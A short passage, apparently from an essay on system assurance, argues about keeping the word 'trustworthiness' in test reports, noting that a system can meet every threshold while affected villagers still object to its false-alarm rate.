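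There is a strong case for dropping the word "trustworthy" from requirements and test reports. Dropping it everywhere would be harder, because it still appears in policies and standards, and an official who has to apply them needs to know which test results count. Tate keeps "trustworthiness" for this reason, but gives it a three-part definition that an assurance case can support. The word also covers whether the nine parts are the right ones, which testing against them can't establish. The aid could meet every threshold and be called "compliant" while villagers under the flight path still objected that nobody had asked how many false alarms they would accept.
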